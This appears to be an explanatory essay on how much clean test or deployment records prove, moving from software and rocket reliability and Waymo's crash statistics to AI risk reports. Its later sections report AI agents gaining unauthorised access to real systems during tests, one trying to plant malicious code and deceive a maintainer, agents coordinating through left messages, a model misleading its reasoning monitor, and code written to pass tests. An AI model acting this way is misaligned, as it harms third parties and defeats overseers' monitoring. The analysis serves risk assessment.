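This is the same as the even-chance forecast for rockets, but with hours in place of flights. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99 percent chance of completing a 10-hour flight without failing, but only a 0.1 percent chance of running for another million hours. It must already have run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of running for a billion more.

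A stronger prior gives a more favorable forecast, but the test adds little to it. With the simplest prior of this kind, an engineer who gives a system an even chance of running 999,000 hours without failure before a 1,000-hour test would give it an even chance of running another million after it passes.

### The case for proof and simple design

Very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know that a program is that reliable before it has been used for years.

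One reply is to rely on mathematical proof. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should keep the design of a life-critical system simple enough to prove correct, with few interacting parts. If proof and inspection make an engineer 99 percent sure that a small program has no dangerous fault, the program has at least a 99 percent chance of running for a billion hours without a dangerous failure. A 1,000-hour test with no failures, on its own, gives about a one-in-a-million chance of running that long without one.

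The 99 percent needs evidence too. Proofs can contain mistakes, and even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may omit something that happens in the real world. Littlewood and Strigini thought statistics on many small, similar programs could justify such confidence. Showing that 99 percent of proved programs are free of dangerous faults would take about 299 of them, all with long, clean histories. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no practical problem for which proof gave almost complete assurance, though they thought it might eventually do so for small, well-understood problems.

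A developer's good record adds less. If a team's last five programs all met their targets, the rule of succession gives the next one a 6 in 7 chance of meeting its targets.

Aviation authorities accepted the limits of testing. They set no numerical target for software errors and instead certified software based on good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini object that this exempts software from a standard that still applies to the rest of the aircraft. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the 2010 edition of the international safety standard IEC 61508 still stated that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

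Britain's nuclear industry was more cautious, and its draft guidelines barred engineers from assuming that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 times it was called on. Testers can check that figure with about 30,000 simulated emergencies, and a separate safety system has to provide any protection needed beyond that.

### How many miles without a death

Matching human drivers is a much easier target. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. At 25 miles an hour, that is one death per 3.7 million hours of driving or so, around 270 times the failure rate allowed for an airliner's critical system.

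Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, treat each mile as a trial. To show at 95 percent confidence that driverless cars cause no more deaths than human drivers, the cars would have to complete this many miles without a death:

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. The table's last column uses a faster pace, the 4 million miles a week that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has reported.

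| Claim about the cars, at 95 percent confidence | Miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate no higher than human drivers', with no injuries | 3.9 million | 1 week |
| Injury rate 20 percent lower | 161 million | 9 months |
| Death rate no higher than human drivers', with no deaths | 275 million | 16 months |
| Death rate 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 55 years |
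| Death rate 5 percent lower | 215 billion | 1,000 years |

(For the rows with a lower rate, Kalra and Paddock assume that the cars really are that much better and ask for an 80 percent chance of showing it.)

Showing an improvement takes many more miles because the difference in deaths has to be larger than chance variation. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause three deaths on average and cars that are 20 percent safer would cause 2.4, a difference too small to detect. Over 11 billion miles, the averages would be 124 and 99. A count of 99 typically varies by about 10 by chance, so a gap of 25 is usually large enough to detect. Detecting a 5 percent improvement instead of 20 percent takes about 19 times as many miles.

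A large improvement is much easier to demonstrate. Cars that cause 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers would have an 87 percent chance of passing a test of about 580 million miles that allows up to two deaths.

The death rate from human driving is also changing. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. At that pace, it would fall another 20 percent in about nine years, so cars that were 20 percent safer than human drivers at the start of a 55-year test could lose that advantage long before the test ended. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety", and recommended other kinds of testing, pilot schemes, and regulations that could change as evidence came in.

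### Waymo's record

Waymo has since driven almost exactly the distance in that calculation. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver up to the end of March. By the end of June, according to Waymo's safety data page, the total was 271.3 million. The page compares the cars' crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

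| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Injury at an intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
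| Airbag deployed in a head-on collision | 13 | 9 | not statistically significant |

(The counts in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.)

Waymo has driven enough miles to show a lower rate of injury crashes than this particular benchmark, both overall and for most of the common crash types. The miles are probably also enough to show a lower rate of serious-injury crashes. With three such crashes, the 95 percent upper limit on the expected number is about 7.8, which is 87 percent below the benchmark. The count may be slightly low, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, but even ten more serious crashes would leave the count 78 percent below the benchmark.

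Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, and the 2026 figures apply the same methods to nearly five times the distance. The earlier results were similar for common crashes, with 92 percent fewer pedestrian injury crashes, according to Waymo. The reduction in suspected serious injuries was 85 percent, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. At the current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had only about 12 serious crashes over 56.7 million miles, so the 2026 figure for serious crashes is much more certain.

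Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of death rates, and it doesn't list deaths separately. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would give an upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the national rate in 2013. The limit would be 1.7 with one death and 2.3 with two.

There is indirect evidence that the cars prevent deaths. If serious crashes are 95 percent rarer and each is as likely to be fatal as a human driver's, deaths should also be 95 percent rarer. But three serious crashes are too few to check whether the cars' crashes are as likely to be fatal. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the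 simulation itself and tested only crashes that human drivers had, which leaves out fatal mistakes that only the software might make.

### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the area, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. This is the right baseline for estimating how the cars change road safety today, but a sober driver in a new car is harder to beat. Nobody has good figures for the miles that sober people drive. For a comparison with newer cars, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90 percent fewer than those from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so the age of the human-driven cars explains very little of the difference.

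How to count crashes that human drivers don't report is also disputed. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because the government estimates that 32 percent never reach the police. Without this correction, the number of injury crashes expected from human drivers falls from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction in such crashes falls from 82 to 74 percent. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries use no such correction.

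The unit of comparison can matter more than the correction. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so American drivers had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. Waymo counts crashed vehicles, so comparing its figure with the national number of crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The human benchmark also varies widely by location, with 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.0 in Phoenix. Waymo weights its benchmark by where its cars drive, which is fairer than using a national average, but it does not adjust for the time of day.

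Analysts also point out that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's figures exclude freeways, where it has driven few miles, and its cities get no appreciable snow. RAND's 275 million miles were calculated for a car that could drive anywhere, from a death rate that covered all roads. Waymo's total is about the same distance but only on surface streets, so it would not pass RAND's test even if nobody had died.

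The most basic objection is that the software changed while the miles were being counted. Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that RAND's calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because dividing them by release would make each comparison weaker. Most of the miles are recent, but a new release could still introduce a fault that none of the earlier miles could have revealed, and every car that received the release would have it.

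At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars cover 16 million miles in four weeks. Human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo's past rate implies about 11, so a new release that was no better than human drivers would be detectable within a month. But human drivers would have only three or four serious crashes over the same distance and, at the national rate, a 16 percent chance of at least one death. Waymo has to judge the risk of these rare crashes before each release, using simulations, tests and a written safety case.

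### Why the driving record became informative

Waymo's record is informative partly because its cars have crashed often enough to measure the rate. With 183 injury crashes, the margin of error is about 15 percent in either direction. Butler and Finelli's flight computer would probably have no failures in a test of any practical length.

Crashes also get recorded, because a federal order requires companies to report even minor ones and the cars' sensors detect bumps that a human driver might never mention. Other researchers can check Waymo's list against the reports the regulator publishes.

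Finally, police records and traffic counts provide a human crash rate for the same areas. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, note that the public crash reports on driverless cars do not include the miles driven, so an outsider can calculate a crash rate only if the company publishes its mileage. Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes, a total that rises as the fleet grows. Comparing that total with human driving requires both the mileage and the human crash rate, which together imply that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

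## What a record of AI use without catastrophe can show

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have a much longer record than Waymo's cars. They process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). If years of this use have brought no catastrophe, it is natural to conclude that the systems are safe.

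Suppose a model has had a billion conversations (an invented number, like those in the other worked examples below) and none led to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit is then 3 catastrophes per billion conversations, a far lower rate than any rocket could demonstrate. But a popular model might have its next ten billion conversations within months, and a rate at that limit would mean an average of 30 catastrophes among them.

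Even this limit is valid only if conversations are the right thing to count, someone would have noticed a failure, and the system and its uses stay the same.

### The argument at its strongest

Anthropic uses a more careful version of the argument that doesn't depend on counting conversations. Its *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, assesses the risk that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 might, without being told to, tamper with an organisation's code, research or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

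The argument starts with earlier models, which customers and Anthropic's own staff had used widely, sometimes for high-stakes work. If any of these models had been consistently pursuing harmful goals, Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs, because it monitors internal use and hears from users, and because its researchers and outside groups look for such behaviour. It saw no significant signs. Its training methods therefore probably don't produce such goals. Opus 4.6 is similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and capability, so it probably doesn't have such goals either.

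Finding no warning signs in an earlier model is better evidence than a count of uneventful conversations, because warning signs should be much more common than catastrophes and people were searching for them. Anthropic says this is "not a fully general form of argument" that could clear all future models in advance. It applies only if the earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and gave no significant warning signs under close scrutiny. Anthropic also relies on tests of Opus 4.6 itself and on evidence that the model could not hide harmful goals from those tests. It considers none of these sufficient alone.

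METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It gave less weight to the much longer record of earlier models, because Opus 4.6 might differ too much from Opus 4.5 for one model's behaviour to provide strong assurance about the other's.

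Anthropic (2025) left most of the evidence from Claude Opus 4's public use out of an earlier pilot report on the same danger, so that the same analysis could cover later models with no record of public use yet. In its review of that report, METR cited experience with previous models as one reason to think that a kind of hidden misbehaviour it was worried about was unlikely.

### What counts as one trial

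Conversations are the right trials to count when a harm arises separately in each one. For example, if a model gives the wrong drug dose in a small, roughly random fraction of its answers about medicine, a long record of those answers is good evidence of how large that fraction is.

If training has given a model a harmful goal, however, every copy of the model has it. All the copies use the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a billion conversations with one model are evidence about a single training run. In the same way, rockets built with one batch of seals amount to a single trial of that batch. If the danger arises once per release and 20 releases have been clean, the upper limit for the next release is

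1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.14

or 14 percent, however many conversations each of the 20 models had.

Even 20 may be too high a count, because one company's releases share data and training methods. Anthropic emphasises this similarity because it makes Opus 4.5's record more relevant to Opus 4.6. But it also means that two similar releases provide less evidence about the next one than two unrelated releases would. If a training method produces harmful goals only in models above a certain level of capability, all 20 releases could have been used without catastrophe simply because none had reached that level.

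Other dangers depend on what a model can do in a conversation. A model that can only chat cannot sabotage a power station's control software, so its conversations reveal little about whether it would if it had access. If only 1,000 of the billion conversations gave the model access to a critical system, only those 1,000 would count as trials, and the upper limit on the chance of sabotage in such a conversation would be 0.3 percent.

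| What the danger depends on | Clean trials in the invented record | 95 percent upper limit | What the limit still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in each conversation | 1 billion conversations | 3 in a billion | 30 events in the next 10 billion |
| Access to a critical system | 1,000 conversations with access | 0.3% | 30 events in the next 10,000 with access |
| The training of each release | 20 releases | 14% | a 1 in 7 chance that the next release is dangerous |

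All three rows could describe the same history, so someone could choose the first to reassure the public or the last to alarm it. The choice should depend on how the particular harm would come about, which engineers have to work out because it can't be determined from the count.

### Whether anyone would have noticed

People notice when a rocket blows up, but a model that puts a subtle flaw into a program or slants the results of a safety study might leave nothing that looks like a failure. If people notice only a fraction d of the failures, then n trials with no known failure give an upper limit of about

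3 / (d × n)

If people notice only one failure in ten, a billion conversations with no known failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in 100 million instead of 3 in a billion. At that rate, the next ten billion conversations could include 300 failures. If only half of all dangerous releases would come to light, the upper limit on the share of releases that are dangerous, after 20 apparently clean ones, rises from 14 to 28 percent.

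A serious AI failure can go unnoticed for months, as events in 2026 showed. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. The earliest dated from April. By publication, Anthropic had made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

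That search missed one set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, dating from January, according to its September assessment of all four incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that almost no other developer could search on this scale.

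Until late July, then, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it knew of no such breach, although at least two had already happened. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of US Representative Greg Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

The wider search is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out other breaches. It found all four known incidents, but at 95 percent confidence, that result is consistent with a search that finds only 47 percent of such incidents. The rate could be even lower for unknown incidents, since the known ones may have been easier to find.

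Anthropic's argument from earlier models also depends on how likely a problem was to show up. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent probability that a training method has given a model dangerous goals. If such a model had an 80 percent chance of showing clear signs, a record without signs lowers the probability to about 2 percent. If the chance was only 10 percent, the same record lowers it only to about 9 percent.

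Anthropic acknowledges that, in the worst case, a model could behave well for months of public use by avoiding every action that might expose it. The company thinks a model at Opus 4.6's level is very unlikely to have become like this without earlier, clumsier failures as a warning. But METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. If that claim is wrong, the lack of warning signs in public use is also weaker evidence.

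### Whether it is still the same system

Vulcan's engineers grounded the rocket for nine months while they redesigned one nozzle. AI developers replace the whole model several times a year and change its tools and permissions between releases. Anthropic gives unusually specific conditions under which its February assessment would stop applying. The company would want new tests for nearly every new model, because small amounts of further training can significantly change how a model behaves. The assessment would also be in doubt after an improvement in reasoning comparable to three months of progress at the pace of early 2025, or after a fivefold increase in the number of trial-and-error training episodes. At the early 2025 pace, a model's record could lose much of its value for its successors within a few months.

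The conditions also cover how people use the model. One is that no major government relies on a Claude model so heavily that the model could influence high-stakes decisions. METR wanted to add a condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's.

In April 2026, Anthropic assessed a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was a bigger advance over Opus 4.6 than earlier releases had been over their predecessors. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) therefore gives less weight to the record of earlier models, though still some. It describes Mythos Preview as apparently the best-behaved model the company had released. It still rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", because the new model was better at getting around restrictions and people used it with less supervision.

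A wider release can also change the risk. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited set of customers, but later made another model, Claude Fable 5, generally available. In the document accompanying the later release, Anthropic noted that general availability created new ways for harm to arise.

After such a change, the weight given to the old trials depends on how confident an analyst is that the new conditions are no worse, as in the example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. Nobody has a good way to quantify that confidence for a new language model with new tools.

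Analysts also need to know which safeguards were on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic ran exchanges with contractors for eleven months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Those exchanges are some evidence of how the model behaves without the filters, but not of how well the filters work. Even that evidence is limited, because contractors are probably not the people most likely to ask for help with a weapon.

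A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. METR thought that models could recognise many of Anthropic's artificial scenarios, which would make good behaviour in them less informative about real use. Anthropic can point out that its past models behaved in much the same way in internal tests, everyday use by staff and customers, and high-stakes work. Problems that appeared after release, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to write code to pass particular tests without solving the task, had generally appeared in testing too. If training tended to produce models that behaved well only when tested, some difference should have been visible after release.

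Comparing a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in deployment is one of the better uses of a deployment record, because it checks the tests instead of replacing them. Anthropic itself says this can't rule out a model that behaves well in both settings because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

### Failures in tests and in ordinary use

The breaches at Hugging Face and at the three organisations all took place during tests of hacking ability. So did an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models. AISI's *Incident Report* gives a count of all the runs, which most such incidents lack. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, an AI agent (a model working through a task by itself over many steps) took actions outside the test, aimed at real people and organisations.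 In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The table gives two-sided 95 percent confidence intervals for the chance of such an action in one run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
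| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 15% |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 4% to 15% |

Nine of the 10 runs involved Mythos 5, so the overall rate of 8 percent describes none of the models well. That rate would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often.

The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions AISI catalogued came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

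These rates don't apply to ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, deliberately allowed internet access, and given the models a hacking task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it had to exceed the intended limits to solve the task, though some agents exceeded them even with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic thinks its own incidents are unlikely to recur in ordinary use, where the normal safeguards are on and nobody is telling the model to attack anything.

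The rate also depends heavily on which trials go into the denominator. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006 in which the model could have reached the internet, or 1 in 23,500. The wider search covered 481 million transcripts, and the seven bad runs known at the time give a rate of 1 in 69 million. The models had not become any safer. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower because Anthropic deliberately searched broadly and included many transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking.

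The incidents still matter even though they happened in tests, because they were near failures, like the damaged seals on Shuttle boosters that came back safely. Anthropic first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had wrongly been told that they had no internet access. In September, after a closer study, it concluded that the models had also tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had recklessly pursued the task when this could do harm. It still found no sign that they had any goal beyond the task.

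In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An estimate based only on the number of catastrophes would have fallen slightly, because there had still been none.

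Ordinary use has caused harm as well. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people abused its publicly available models, including for cyberattacks. These cases contradict the broader claim that wide use has been harmless, though they don't amount to a catastrophe.

### What wide use does establish

A long deployment record is strong evidence against harms that are frequent and visible. Suppose a model caused a certain kind of accident in one conversation in a million, and people noticed only one accident in ten. A billion conversations would then produce about 100 known accidents. If there are none, the true rate must be much lower, and no plausible error in the detection rate would change that conclusion. Small tests before release could not have shown that the rate was this low for a system that answers questions from the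 whole public.

Repeated attempts also make hidden problems easier to find. If a monitor catches one harmful attempt in ten and a model makes 30 attempts, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96

Anthropic's August risk report relies partly on this reasoning for harms the company could still reverse after discovering them. If a harm is irreversible after the first attempt, the chance of catching it in time is one in ten.

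The 96 percent figure also assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its old incidents, the ones that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and this misled the monitors too. If the same reasoning misled a monitor every time, the monitor would be no more likely to catch at least one of 30 attempts than to catch a single attempt.

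Other safeguards did better. Anthropic found that its new monitors for blocking actions as they happen caught the behaviours reliably, and that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three of the main incidents. AISI discovered its incident within three days of the first unsanctioned action, whereas Anthropic's January incident took about seven months to discover. Detecting nine failures in ten instead of one in ten tightens the limit ninefold without more conversations. It also makes the earlier record more useful if developers have kept the transcripts and can search them again.

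A developer can also use evidence other than the absence of catastrophes. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic separately assessed the chance that the model would attempt something harmful and the chance that the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. Rocket risk assessments break down accident sequences in the same way. Developers can test security by attacking it many times, whereas they can't test for catastrophe directly. But the two chances aren't independent, because a model that is better at hacking may be more likely both to find a harmful shortcut and to get past monitoring and security.

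### Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Developers can also learn more from each trial than whether it ended badly. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, use this randomness to estimate risks too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

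They first estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour being studied. The direct method is to ask the same question many times. To save computation, most of their experiments instead calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

The next step is to look at the worst queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. It is roughly what to expect from the worst query in a set of n. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow a power law,

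−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−b)

where A and b are constants. They estimate these from the ten worst queries in a small test, then extend the curve to the number of queries expected after release.

Suppose the worst of 100 test queries has a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The logarithm on the left has then shrunk by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the power law implies that it will shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase:

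| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answers and might conclude that the model was safe. According to the forecast, at least one of the first million users will probably find a query that gets a harmful answer about once in 15 tries.

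Many queries with tiny elicitation probabilities can also add up. If the model answers each of n queries once and their probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With a billion queries that each have a 1 in a billion chance, this comes to 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before their final training. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query in 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the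 queries. A forecast within a factor of ten is very useful to a developer deciding whether to patch a weakness, but an error of that size could change whether a catastrophe appears less likely than some strict limit.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the real ones. A developer can come closer to this by sampling from a trial release, but people's questions change over time, and the experiments covered only attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers. The method also assumes that the curve continues smoothly. If one query in ten million contains a phrase that triggers a different kind of behaviour, a test of 1,000 queries will probably show no sign of it. And if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, the test will give low elicitation probabilities that may not hold in real use.

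Anthropic used a related technique after the 2026 incidents. It restarted its models from points partway through the recorded runs, sometimes with altered evidence, to see what else they might have done. In July, the company had been encouraged that one model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs, so its good behaviour in the original may have been luck. Anyone relying on a log of outcomes would have counted the original run as a success for the model's judgment.

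Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent. These rates can be used as the probability of one step in an accident sequence. If 1 test in 10,000 had the same faulty setup, the chance of a harmful action would be about 8 in 100,000 per test with Mythos 5 and 3 in 100,000 with the newer models.

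Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The calculation also covers only a danger that Anthropic already knew about. Before the incidents, it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and it thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.
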